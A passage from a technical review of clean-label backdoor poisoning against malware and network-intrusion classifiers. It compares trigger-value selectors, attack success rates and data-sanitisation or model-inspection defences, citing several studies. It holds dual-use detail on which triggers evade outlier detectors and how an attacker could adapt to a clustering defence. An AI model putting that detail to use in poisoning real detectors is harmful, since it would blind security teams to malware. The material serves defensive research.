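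With an eight-feature trigger and 1% of the training set poisoned, the attack success rate against boosted trees was 97% for CountAbsSHAP, 85% for MinPopulation and 76% for CombinedSHAP. With 16 features, all three exceeded 99.8%. An attacker who can set 16 features freely may therefore sacrifice almost no attack success by using common values.

The results against neural networks are harder to interpret. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested triggered malware on an unpoisoned network. The network detected every file with an eight-feature MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP trigger, but only 26% of those with a CombinedSHAP trigger. Much of CombinedSHAP's success against neural networks is therefore ordinary evasion, which needs no poisoning, as with the Generated trigger on traffic.

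### What the defences removed

Severi and colleagues then tested three ways of cleaning the training data. For these tests, they limited the attacker to 17 features that a program can change in a real Windows file, and added 6,000 poisoned files to about 300,000 benign ones. The defender looked only at the 32 most important features. Isolation Forest, the anomaly detector used in the traffic tests, gave these results with boosted trees:

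| Trigger values | Success before cleaning | Poisoned files removed | Clean benign files removed | Success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | 41% | 6,000 | 11,184 | 0.8% |
| CountAbsSHAP | 44% | 6,000 | 11,480 | 0.8% |
| CombinedSHAP | 17% | 204 | 8,927 | 16% |

CombinedSHAP is by far the weakest attack before cleaning but the only one that still works afterward. Isolation Forest removed 3.4% of CombinedSHAP's poisoned files and 3.0% of the clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

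Even the rare values were easy to find only because the defender checked the right features. When Severi and colleagues ran Isolation Forest on all 2,351 features, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

The other two defences did worse. Spectral signatures, which removes the points furthest along the data's main direction of variation, discarded 15% of the benign-labelled files. For MinPopulation and CountAbsSHAP, that included about 16% of the poisoned files, roughly what random removal would have caught. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, caught 64% of the MinPopulation poison aimed at the boosted trees but also discarded a third of the clean benign files.

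### Eight selectors on two datasets

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Tri Budi Sabdo Utomo and colleagues isolated the effect of a trigger's values by keeping its features fixed and changing only the rule for choosing the values. They trained boosted trees on two collections of Windows files, EMBER 2018 and the 64-bit part of EMBER 2024. The training sets had 120,000 and 208,000 files, half of them malicious, and the triggers used 17 and 19 features. They poisoned 1% of each training set.

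They added five selectors to the three from 2020:

- **LowSignedSHAP** picks values that push predictions towards benign.
- **FreqBoundedSigned** does the same, but only among values within a set range of frequencies.
- **Quantile95** takes the 95th percentile of each feature.
- **CorrCountAbsSHAP** looks for values with low absolute SHAP that also occur together in real files.
- **BenignPrototype** copies values from representative benign files.

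Utomo and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which benign files to poison. One was a random draw, and the other picked the benign files most similar to malware. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the share of poisoned files that Isolation Forest removed, both in per cent:

| Selector | 2018, random files | 2018, malware-like files | 2024, random files | 2024, malware-like files |
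|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinPopulation | 77.7 / 100 | 97.9 / 100 | 15.7 / 100 | 99.1 / 100 |
| CountAbsSHAP | 69.7 / 100 | 98.9 / 99.7 | 15.4 / 100 | 99.0 / 100 |
| LowSignedSHAP | 74.8 / 98.5 | 88.7 / 98.6 | 17.4 / 98.6 | 93.4 / 99.0 |
| FreqBoundedSigned | 60.7 / 89.0 | 95.4 / 90.3 | 15.5 / 83.6 | 95.8 / 78.9 |
| Quantile95 | 45.6 / 26.3 | 93.7 / 6.3 | 9.7 / 22.8 | 92.7 / 29.1 |
| CorrCountAbsSHAP | 28.8 / 3.6 | 79.3 / 1.1 | 11.4 / 2.8 | 98.9 / 10.3 |
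| CombinedSHAP | 46.9 / 0.08 | 86.9 / 0 | 7.2 / 1.2 | 72.3 / 2.6 |
| BenignPrototype | 5.8 / 0.04 | 42.7 / 0 | 2.7 / 0 | 67.2 / 0 |

In the first column, the more successful attack was easier to detect. MinPopulation succeeded 77.7% of the time, but Isolation Forest removed all of its poison. CombinedSHAP succeeded 46.9% of the time, and Isolation Forest removed 0.08% of its poison. The researchers set Isolation Forest to flag 2% of the data, so removing data at random would have caught about 2% of the poison. On EMBER 2018, CombinedSHAP's poisoned files were less likely to be flagged than an average file.

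The results in the third column show the risk of relying on one dataset. With random files from EMBER 2024, no selector succeeded more than 17.4% of the time. All of MinPopulation's poisoned samples were still removed, so on this dataset the attack was easy to detect and had little success.

Some of the averages are also uncertain. The standard deviation is 19 points for CorrCountAbsSHAP's 79.3% and 17.5 points for CombinedSHAP's 72.3%. The paper reports three runs per result, but BenignPrototype's 0.04% fits two runs better. If one file in 1,200 was removed in a single run, the average would be 0.03% over three runs and 0.04% over two.

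### Success before or after cleaning?

All the success rates in that table are for a model trained on the full poisoned data. Utomo and colleagues measured the sanitizers separately and report no success rates for a model trained on cleaned data. MinPopulation's 97.9% and 100% therefore do not show that the attack beats the defence. If the defender removes every poisoned file before training, the model will not learn the backdoor.

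CombinedSHAP's 86.9% would probably change little after cleaning, because Isolation Forest removed none of its poison. The selectors in the middle are harder to judge. Removing 89% of FreqBoundedSigned's 1,200 poisoned files leaves about 130, or 0.11% of the training set, and a few poisoned points can be enough.

The 2020 paper, which did retrain after cleaning, shows that the share of poison removed can be misleading. In the MinPopulation attack on the neural network, HDBSCAN removed 51% of the poison, but the attack's success rose from 59% to 65%. HDBSCAN had also removed 46% of the clean benign files, so the poison made up nearly the same share of the benign class as before.

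Utomo and colleagues also tried other sanitizers, including HDBSCAN. With malware-like files, it removed 26.5 to 43.7% of the poison from CorrCountAbsSHAP and Quantile95, and 64.1 to 76.8% from MinPopulation and CountAbsSHAP. Isolation Forest gave the same order, but Utomo and colleagues do not report how many clean files HDBSCAN removed. If it removed a third of them, as it did in 2020, removing 30% of the poison would be no better than chance.

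### Which benign points to poison

Choosing malware-like files to carry the trigger raised CombinedSHAP's success from 46.9% to 86.9% on EMBER 2018 and from 7.2% to 72.3% on EMBER 2024. The trigger's values come from the original training data and do not depend on which files carry them, so evasion alone can't explain the increase.

This is probably because a benign file that looks like malware is hard to classify correctly without the trigger. Turner and colleagues found the same effect with pictures of birds.

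Tian and colleagues tested this idea more directly. They trained classifiers on most of the benign files, scored how benign the remaining files looked, and repeated this until every file had a score. A file's p-value is the share of benign files that look no more benign than it does. If 6 of 1,000 files do, the p-value is 0.006. They poisoned files whose p-values were below 0.01 and compared the results with those of an older method that picks the benign files closest to the target malware in feature space.

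With 30 poisoned files among 300,000 benign ones and an eight-feature CountAbsSHAP trigger, the attack on a neural network succeeded 45% of the time when the files were chosen by the older method and 93% when they were chosen for low p-values. Being close to malware in raw distance is evidently not the same as being hard to classify. A second trigger, built from the sparsest values that could be found, succeeded more than 99.9% of the time with either method, so the choice of files hardly matters when the trigger's values are rare enough.

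The attack was much less effective when designed with a neural network and used against boosted trees, although the choice of files still mattered.

In all four of Utomo and colleagues' settings, Isolation Forest removed every file whose trigger used the rarest values, regardless of which benign files carried it. The success of a well-hidden trigger varies a great deal with the choice of files, because it depends on how much the classifier relies on the trigger to classify the poisoned files correctly. Hiding the trigger still reduced success when the files were better chosen. With those files, the gap in success between MinPopulation and CombinedSHAP shrank from 31 to 11 percentage points on EMBER 2018 but grew from 9 to 27 on EMBER 2024. On EMBER 2024, CorrCountAbsSHAP was the better compromise, with 98.9% success and 10.3% of its poisoned files removed.

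Detectability also depends on the defence. Tian and colleagues' triggers use very rare values, yet five of the eight defences they tried were ineffective, and the other three either damaged the model or worked only on some datasets. Perhaps the attack needs so few poisoned files that defences have too little to detect.

### More conspicuous is not always more effective

An attacker may also gain nothing from making a trigger more extreme. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied attacks on linear models in which the attacker adds a pattern of strength $\alpha$ to training points and changes their labels. They prove that, for squared loss, the weight $h$ that the model gives the pattern is approximately

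$$h(\alpha) = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and depend on the data and the poisoning rate. The weight peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls.

Suppose the pattern has to add 1 to a poisoned point's score for the model to fit its label. The model then needs a weight of 0.5 on the pattern if the training trigger has strength 2, but only 0.1 if it has strength 10. If the attacker can later show the pattern only at strength 0.5, it adds 0.25 to the score in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a deep network trained on photographs.

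A traffic attacker uses the same trigger in training and afterwards, so the effect on the score becomes $\alpha h(\alpha)$, which rises with $\alpha$ but levels off at $A/C$. Beyond some point, a stronger trigger mostly makes the poison easier to find. The limit is sharper for decision trees, because every value above a threshold has the same effect. Isolation Forest, however, isolates an extreme value faster than a moderate one.

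Flynn and colleagues also prove that the best direction for a trigger is the one in which the clean data vary least. This fits Wang and colleagues' result on falling density. It also explains why effective triggers tend to be visible, since a small shift along a feature that hardly varies is large compared with that feature's normal range.

Some defences examine the trained model, looking for directions in which a small change of input causes a large change of output. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculates when a backdoor leaves such a trace. For one common type of non-linear model, the trace is

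$$\Lambda = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4} (\Delta f)^2,$$

where $\Delta f$ is the backdoor's effect on the output, $r$ is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned training points, and $\ell$ is the distance over which the model treats inputs as similar. With $\ell = 1$, reducing $r$ from 1 to 0.1 leaves a hundredth of the trace for the same effect. If the triggered input nearly coincides with the poison, the backdoor can work while this kind of inspection finds nothing. Linear models offer no such hiding place.

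The result assumes changed labels, and it would be hard to exploit in a clean-label attack, where the malware's other features separate it from the poisoned points. The malware and the poisoned points would have to become close in the model's internal representation, and nobody seems to have checked whether they do. Granziol proposes penalising sensitivity during training, which weakened the backdoors in his image experiments but always reduced accuracy on clean data.

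### Can anyone tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

Suppose a company's security team runs a scanner every night that tries to connect to hundreds of machines, and the operator correctly labels its traffic benign. The classifier learns that such bursts of connection attempts are benign, so it misses malware that imitates the scanner. It behaves as if someone had planted a backdoor, even though nobody has tampered with the training data.

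Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this problem is general. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in a large image collection without changing the labels. Models trained on those pictures then tended to classify other animals and objects with hats as cats. A cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label, so a defender has no obvious reason to remove it. In the unmodified collection, a tennis ball already works as a trigger for the class "tennis ball".

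Researchers have concluded that no method can detect backdoors without assuming something about the clean data or the attack. One defence assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones. Clean-label poison can violate this assumption because each poisoned point is also a genuine, correctly labelled example.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with a feature when the training set contains $k$ other examples with it. The feature's strength is

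$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the effect of adding one more. If a trigger is not the strongest feature, some other feature would make a better trigger, and a defender has no reason to single out the attacker's.

This ties detection to success, but the strength can disappear when there is too much poison. In the earlier example of a region with 50 malicious points, $k$ poisoned points make the benign share $k/(50+k)$. Adding one more poisoned point raises that share by 0.77 percentage points when there are already 30, but by only 0.005 percentage points when there are 1,000. Khaddaj and colleagues had this problem in their most heavily poisoned test, where the method failed until they estimated the strength from smaller random subsets of the data.

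The defence raised accuracy on triggered images from 42% to 85% against a clean-label attack that poisoned 5% of the images, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87% to 85%. Spectral signatures did as well in that test, but not in a harder clean-label test. The defence required training 100,000 models for each experiment. At ten seconds per model, an operator with one machine would need more than 11 days. That is conceivable for boosted trees if the operator rarely retrains.

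An attacker who settles for modest success could still stay below the strongest natural feature. But according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), no data-poisoning attack has been formally proven undetectable, and claims of stealth rest on informal measures or tests against particular defences. The operator in the scanner example can also use information outside the 33 features, such as which machine sent the traffic and whether anyone authorised it.

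### What would change with traffic

No published test on traffic seems to vary a trigger's values and measure both attack success and the share of poison removed. The closest study, *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, varies which feature carries the trigger. On CIC IDS 2018, triggers in timing features, such as the longest gap between packets, worked almost perfectly at the lowest poisoning rates, while triggers in packets per second needed far more poison. The study doesn't compare how easily a sanitizer would find the poisoned flows for each feature.

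The malware figures should not be applied directly to the traffic attack. Quantile95 and the main study's heuristic both use a 95th percentile, but the traffic attack takes it from the malicious points, so its values may be much rarer among benign points, and easier to detect, than Quantile95's.

The sums in a traffic trigger also change with the machine's other traffic, so the pattern should be harder to find, and harder for the classifier to learn, than the exact values in the malware experiments.

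Choosing the best points to poison would also be much harder for malware on one office computer. Utomo and colleagues could search a whole dataset for malware-like benign files, but this malware would have to wait until the user's own traffic happened to look suspicious. If 1% of the 2,880 half-minute windows in a day look suspicious, collecting 1,000 poisoned points takes about five weeks, a hundred times as long as it would using every window.

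Benign traffic that already resembles a botnet's is also the most likely to lose its benign label. Severi and colleagues added triggers to 75 randomly chosen benign files, and all 75 still passed as benign in a sandbox that runs and analyses programs. But adding botnet-like connections to traffic that already resembles a botnet's produces the kind of traffic that a behavioural rule would flag or an analyst would want to see.

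## Cleaning the training data and inspecting the trained model

An operator can defend against a backdoor before training, by removing suspicious points from the data, or after training, by examining and changing the classifier. Most methods of both kinds come from image recognition, and few suit a traffic classifier.

### Why defences for images transfer poorly

Many defences for image classifiers use the activations in a neural network's last hidden layer, where poisoned images often separate from clean ones. Boosted trees have no hidden layers, and applying the same methods to their input features is a poor substitute, as tests of the spectral signatures defence on malware files showed.

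Other defences search the trained model for the class the attacker is targeting. For each class, Neural Cleanse computes the smallest pattern that makes the model assign any picture to that class, and it raises an alarm if one class has an unusually small pattern. This works with dozens of classes, but a malware detector has only two, and it is impossible to tell from two pattern sizes alone which one is unusual.

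A third group of defenses offers mathematical guarantees, but weak ones. Severi and colleagues (2024) cite a method that splits the training set into parts and trains one model on each, so that a poisoned point can affect only one model. With 250 parts, it guarantees that adding or deleting nine training pictures won't change the answer for half of a photograph collection. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the CTU-13 training set probably contains about 132 poisoned points. Splitting its roughly 976 malicious points into 250 parts would also leave each model with about four examples of malware. Severi and colleagues rule out such methods because the methods degrade the classifier too much for a product that must keep false alarms rare.

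General outlier detectors can be run on any table, but they can miss a backdoor completely. In the *CatBack* experiments, which poisoned 2% of the rows, Isolation Forest found none of the 520 poisoned rows in one dataset and none of the 9,296 in another. The clustering method DBSCAN found about a fifth of the poisoned rows, but its F1 score was at most 0.02, lower than the 0.04 that flagging every row would have scored.

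### Making a network forget

If a network already classifies its clean data almost perfectly, more training on the same data barely changes its weights, so the backdoor survives. In *Selective Amnesia*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022) therefore first train the network on clean pictures with wrong labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. They then train it on correct labels, which restores the task but not the backdoor, because none of the pictures contain the trigger.

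On three image datasets, this removed almost all of the backdoor's effect. The defender needed clean data equal to 0.1% of the training set for the forgetting step and 10% for the recovery step.

Severi and colleagues adapted the method to the CTU-13 neural network. Clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not prevent the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 0.65 to 0.30, and even 10% did not stop it completely.

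One reason may be the number of classes. Random wrong labels teach a network to guess when there are ten classes, but with two, the only wrong label is the opposite one. Zhu and colleagues end the forgetting step when accuracy falls below a threshold, which is 60% for two classes under their formula. Since nearly all CTU-13 traffic is benign, a network could fall below 60% just by shifting towards "malicious" on all traffic. The recovery step would then reverse that shift and could also restore the backdoor. This is a guess, and the adapted version may have used a different stopping rule.

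Vetting the clean data also takes a long time. If the training set has 132,265 points, as estimated earlier, 5% is about 6,600 points. At 80 a day, the figure Apruzzese and colleagues cite for malware samples, vetting them takes 83 working days.

### Growing a clean set from the largest cluster

In the 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues propose a defence that relies on two facts about the attack rather than on vetted data. First, a clean-label attacker poisons only benign-labelled points, so the defender can trust the points labelled malicious. Second, the trigger uses features that matter to the classifier, so the defender can ignore most other features.

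The defender first fits a decision tree to some of the data and keeps the four of 1,152 features with the highest information gain. The OPTICS algorithm then clusters the benign-labelled points by these features. It grows each cluster outwards from a dense patch, so the defender does not have to choose the number of clusters in advance. Poisoned points have similar trigger values and tend to fall into a few small clusters.

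The defender still doesn't know which clusters those are. The largest, which usually holds at least half of the training set, is probably clean. So the defender trains a first model on that cluster and all the malicious points, and then measures how badly the model does on every other cluster. If $q(x)$ is the model's probability that point $x$ is malicious, the average loss on a benign-labelled cluster $C$ is

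$$L(C) = -\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \ln\big(1 - q(x)\big).$$

The 5% of clusters with the lowest loss join the clean set, the defender trains a new model, and the scoring starts again. Here are two rounds with invented clusters, assuming that all points in a cluster get the same probability:

| Cluster | Probability of malicious, round 1 | Loss | Probability of malicious, round 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
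| Name lookups | 0.05 | 0.05 | joined the clean set | – |
| Software updates | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Nightly scan by the security team | 0.80 | 1.61 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| Poisoned points | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

The software updates join the training set next because they resemble traffic that the model has now been trained on. The poisoned points stay at the bottom of the ranking because the trigger's values are typical of malware and no clean benign cluster resembles them. Unfortunately, the nightly scan also stays near the bottom.

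Severi and colleagues stop when 80% of the clusters have joined, which takes 16 rounds. An earlier version of the method trained a separate model for each cluster, and some of their experiments had more than 1,000 clusters.

The defender can then discard the remaining clusters or patch them. Patching overwrites the points' most important features with values drawn at random from the clean set, to try to erase the trigger while keeping the other information in the points that is useful for training.

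### Results on CTU-13

These are the results for boosted trees and the Full trigger. Each figure is an average over attacks that chose features by information gain and by SHAP, and all are in per cent:

| Poisoning rate | ASR, no defence | ASR, discard | ASR, patch | False positives, discard | False positives, patch | F1, discard | F1, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 85.93 | 90.61 |
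| 0.5 | 85.80 | 6.45 | 10.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 94.84 | 93.19 |
| 1 | 88.45 | 0.15 | 9.75 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 95.43 | 93.37 |
| 2 | 85.75 | 0.00 | 9.30 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 87.13 | 92.64 |
| 5 | 79.90 | 0.00 | 10.95 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 96.50 | 95.27 |

Discarding nearly eliminates the attack. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it cuts the attack's success rate from 88.45% to 0.15%, while patching cuts it to 9.75%. The exception is a success rate of 6.45% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which could come from one run out of ten where the filter failed and the attack succeeded on about 65% of the points.

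Severi and colleagues recommend patching to defenders who will accept a little more risk for a better classifier. The table only partly supports this. Discarding has the higher F1 at three of the five poisoning rates, but patching has the higher average because discarding did badly at 0.1% and 2%. These bad results don't follow the amount of poison, so they probably depend on which clean clusters were left over at the end.

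Even these low false positive rates produce many false alarms, because a network carries a lot of benign traffic. An office with 350 computers that each use one port in every half-minute window generates about a million data points a day. A false positive rate of 0.02% means 200 false alarms a day, and 0.21% means 2,100. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alarm, the lower rate requires four full-time analysts and the higher rate requires 44.

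Severi and colleagues also tried removing fewer clusters. They measured how much the loss on each cluster changed when they added it to the clean set, and flagged only clusters whose change was unusual by a two-standard-deviation threshold. When they discarded the flagged clusters, the false positive rate fell to 0.01% or less, about 100 false alarms a day in the same office, and F1 rose to around 97%. The attack still failed completely at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but at higher rates it succeeded on 30% to 53% of the points. An operator who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned can't tell which case applies.

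### Where the clustering defence breaks down

The neural network did much worse. When the filter discarded data at the 80% threshold, the network's F1 on clean traffic was between 46% and 65%, compared with 92.7% for the original network. Its false positive rate was 0.83% to 1.62%, or 8,300 to 16,200 false alarms a day in the example. Between 11% and 32% of the poisoned points also got through the filter. Severi and colleagues call their method "model-agnostic", and it does run on any classifier, but the resulting neural network is too inaccurate to deploy.

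On malware files, discarding still worked reasonably well. It cut attack success rates from 25–99% to 6–21%, with a false positive rate of about 2%. Patching sometimes helped the attacker. In the version that picks clusters by their change in loss, patching raised the success rate of the CombinedSHAP trigger from 4% to 20% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Patching may overwrite the features that made the poisoned files look benign but miss part of the trigger. The files would then be harder to classify, so the model would rely more on what remains of the trigger, much as models did with the distorted pictures of Turner and colleagues.

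The Generated trigger is the more serious problem for traffic. With boosted trees, between 31% and 65% of its poisoned points joined the clean set before the 80% threshold. The version that looks for unusual changes in loss hardly helped:

| Poisoning rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR of the Generated trigger, no defence | 29.75% | 42.05% | 51.65% | 51.25% | 62.05% |
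| ASR after discarding unusual clusters | 35.80% | 40.95% | 39.40% | 46.20% | 42.95% |

Severi and colleagues are not very worried by this, because they think the Generated trigger was designed for stealth and has limited success. Yet in 2023 they reported success rates above 0.8 for the same trigger against boosted trees, at poisoning rates of 0.5% or more. The 2024 figures also include attacks that used SHAP, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

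This difference affects how effective the filter appears. At a poisoning rate of 1%, about 49% of the Generated trigger's points got past it, leaving roughly as much poison as an attack at 0.5%. An attack at that rate has a success rate above 0.8 in the 2023 figures, but about 0.42 in the 2024 figures.

Whether 0.42 counts as limited depends on how long the malware has to stay hidden. If it needs to evade the classifier only once, 0.42 is a serious threat. If it communicates in ten windows and the classifier's verdicts are independent, the chance that all ten pass is about 0.0002. The verdicts on one machine's traffic are probably related, so the true chance is higher.

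### An attacker who knows about the defence

All these tests use attacks designed before the defence existed. Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt by splitting the trigger between relevant and irrelevant features. The poisoned points would then be less likely to cluster in the four features that the defender examines. They expect this to make the attack less successful too, but they didn't test it.

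It is hard to predict how much success the attacker would lose by avoiding the defender's four features. The defender ranks features by information gain, and an attacker with a similar sample of traffic can compute nearly the same ranking. But tree-based rankings typically give high scores to only one to three features, so avoiding all four could remove most of the trigger's effect. Copied connections also change many features at once, including ones the attacker would rather leave unchanged. On the other hand, the malware experiments showed that a trigger built entirely from common values can still work well if the attacker picks suitable files to carry it.

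The defender could respond by clustering on eight or sixteen features, or on several random sets of them. More features make clustering less reliable, because points tend to be far apart in many dimensions. A fair test would let the attacker see the number of features, the clustering algorithm and the stopping threshold before choosing a trigger, and would then measure the attack success rate after cleaning.

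### Looking for disagreement

*Nested training* finds suspicious points by training several classifiers on different parts of the data and checking where they disagree. Suppose 100 poisoned points are spread unevenly across ten subsets. A classifier trained on many of them labels traffic with the trigger as benign, while one trained on few labels it as malicious. All ten classifiers give ordinary web traffic the same label.

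Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models*, introduced the method for network intrusion detection. Their attack inserted mislabelled points close to real ones and reduced a model's accuracy from 95% to less than 50%. An ensemble of ten support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, withstood poisoning of up to 30% of the training data. But the attack used false labels to lower accuracy in general, so resistance to it is little evidence of resistance to clean-label backdoors.

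*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) tests a defense against clean-label poisoning on malware files. The defense uses the fact that small random changes to the features affect poisoned samples more than clean ones. It raised the accuracy on triggered malware from 3.42% to 93.2%.

Ho and colleagues also found that the triggered malware often evaded a classifier that had not been poisoned. Nested training raised that classifier's accuracy on the malware from 3.57% to 93.2%, the same level it reached with the poisoned classifier. Since removing poison can't explain the improvement in the clean classifier, some of the improvement in the poisoned one may also come from a general resistance to evasion. Severi and colleagues, who share an author with both papers, describe the method as resource-intensive and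 say that it degrades the model's performance.

An operator who can't retrain the classifier can use the same sensitivity to noise to filter incoming traffic. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues assume that the classifier already has a backdoor. They overwrite some of an input's important features with values from random malicious samples and check how the classifier's score changes. If a trigger was making the classifier label the input benign, damaging that trigger should change the score a lot.

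They tested this filter on a network that reads the raw bytes of botnet and application traffic as small images, after poisoning 5% of the benign training samples without changing their labels. In one experiment, replacing 100 bytes changed the score of triggered samples by about 225% and that of familiar clean traffic by 25% to 75%. The score of Gmail traffic, which they had left out of training, changed by about 150%. The best alarm threshold was between 140% and 160%, so the filter would probably reject much of the traffic from a newly installed program that behaved like Gmail.

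An older filter called DUBIOUS had the same weakness. It caught 96% of the triggered samples, but its overall error rate was 32%, mostly from false alarms on benign traffic. On the unfamiliar Gmail traffic, the error rate was 72%.

### Searching the trained model for a trigger

*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* starts from a trained neural network. How much poisoned data a backdoor needs depends on the feature and the attack, although the paper is best known for its claim that 0.001% of the training data is enough. For brute-force password attacks, the table of repair results lists a success rate of 0.28 at 0.001%, 0.79 at 0.002% and 1.00 at 0.005%.

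The paper doesn't state whether the poisoned flows kept their original labels. If the researchers relabelled attack flows as benign, their task was much easier than a clean-label attacker's, so the 0.001% isn't directly comparable with the 0.1% in the main study.

The defence looks for the trigger one feature at a time. It takes flows from an attack class and changes the feature in three ways: adding a number to it, setting it to a fixed value, or replacing it with a value drawn from benign traffic. For each feature, it records the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the classifier label at least a chosen share of the flows, say 80%, as benign.

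A backdoor should make that change small. But clean networks are also very sensitive to some features, which can hide the backdoor. When the researchers poisoned the number of packets per second sent back to the originator, the search ranked that feature 21st. It needed a change of 4.0, while the top-ranked feature, which they had not poisoned, needed 0.48.

They therefore compare the network with a second one of the same design. The second network learns from a small trusted part of the data by *distillation*, in which one model learns to imitate another's behaviour. Let $a_i$ be the difference between the two networks in the smallest change for feature $i$, and $b_i$ the difference in the highest success rate that changing the feature achieves. After dividing each by its largest value over all features, the score is

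$$\text{score}_i = \frac{a_i + b_i + \sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2}}{3}.$$

When the trigger was in the flow's duration, that feature scored 1.070 and the next highest scored 0.667. When the trigger was in the total time between returning packets, that feature scored 0.889, below the 0.914 of an untouched feature, the number of returning packets per second. This second result contradicts the paper's claim that the poisoned feature is clearly separated in every scenario. An analyst would still have looked in roughly the right place, because both features describe returning packets.

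A bigger weakness of the score is that at least one feature always scores 0.667 or more, even if both networks are clean. The feature with the largest difference in the smallest change has $a_i = 1$, so its score is at least $(1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.667$. The ranking can suggest where a backdoor is, but a high score doesn't show that one exists. Comparing many pairs of clean networks would show what scores to expect without a backdoor.

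To repair the network, the researchers identify the neurons that respond differently to the trigger, switch them off one after another until the attack stops working, and then train briefly on clean data:

| Poisoning rate | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR before repair | 28% | 79% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ASR after repair | 3% | 1% | 26% | 1% | 1% |

The exception occurs at 0.005%, the lowest rate in the table at which the attack always succeeded, and the paper treats this as significant. The exception could equally result from one unlucky training run, since the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs.

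Pruning worked less well in *CatBack*, where it left attack success rates of 66% and 75% on two networks for tabular data. Knowing the trigger probably helps, because the defender can then measure the attack's success rate after pruning each neuron and continue until the attack fails.

The traffic attack in the main study would be harder to detect with this search because its trigger changes eight selected features and many others along with them. Changing any one feature may not be enough to activate that backdoor. Checking every pair of 80 features would take 3,160 searches instead of 80, and there are too many sets of eight to check.

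### Following the paths through a network

*Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* presents a way to find several trigger features at once in ReLU networks, whose neurons output the larger of zero and their weighted input. For any one input, some neurons output zero and drop out. The rest compute a weighted sum of the input features, which shows how much each feature contributed to the network's answer.

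A tiny example network has two features and two neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - 3x_1)$, and its output is $3h_1 + 4h_2$. For the input $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, the second neuron outputs zero, so the network outputs $3(2x_1 - x_2) = 6x_1 - 3x_2 = 9$. The first feature contributes 12 and the second contributes −3. The connections through $h_1$ are the *active paths* for this input.

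The defender computes how much each feature contributes to the classification of every flow that the network labels benign, then clusters the flows by these contributions. If a trigger causes the benign classification, its features should contribute similarly each time, so the triggered flows form a cluster. Comparing this cluster's average contributions with those of the largest cluster reveals the trigger's features.

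The researchers tested this on 1.9 million flows from a simulated company. Their trigger was in the time-to-live value, a counter in each packet that every router lowers by one. Its maximum per flow was between 62 and 64 in clean traffic, and they set it to 66 in 1% of the flows. Half of those flows were malicious, and the researchers relabelled them as benign, so this was not a clean-label attack.

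The method found two clusters. All 3,233 flows in the smaller one had the value 66, compared with 3 of the 38,642 flows in the larger. To remove the backdoor, the researchers set to zero the weights that carried the feature into the first layer along the paths typical of the suspicious cluster. The network needed no further training:

| Trigger | Accuracy on triggered malicious flows, before | After | Accuracy on clean malicious flows, before | After |
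|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 5.19% | 90.91% | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| Two features | 0.00% | 90.48% | 90.91% | 90.91% |

The repair is impressive, but the case was easy. No clean flow had a time-to-live value of 66, so listing the feature's values would also have exposed the trigger. Removing the time-to-live feature could also have little effect on detection, because the network hardly used it to recognise attacks. The main study's trigger is in the features that the classifier relies on most, where cutting weights could damage ordinary detection.

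The paper also reports that each feature's contribution stood out less when two features shared the trigger, so a trigger spread over eight features may be harder to see. A human has to make the final decision because the method can't tell a backdoor from a harmless quirk of the data. For example, traffic from the nightly scan run by the company's security team might well form a suspicious cluster.

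### What each defence requires

The defences differ most in what the operator must already have:

| Defence | Training data | Trained model | Trusted clean data | Use with boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Amnesia | Not needed | Full access | More than 10% of the training set to stop the attack on CTU-13 | No |
| Clustering and loss | All of it | Not needed | None | Yes |
| Noise filter for incoming traffic | Malicious samples | Scores only | Enough to set a threshold | Untested |
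| Feature search and pruning | Not needed | Full access | A small trusted part, and new clean data for the repair | Search only, untested |
| Active paths | Traffic that contains the trigger | Full access | None | No |

An operator who downloads a trained model can't clean its training data and has to rely on methods that inspect or alter the model. Active paths help only if the operator also has traffic that carries the trigger, and an attacker may not send any until the day of the attack.

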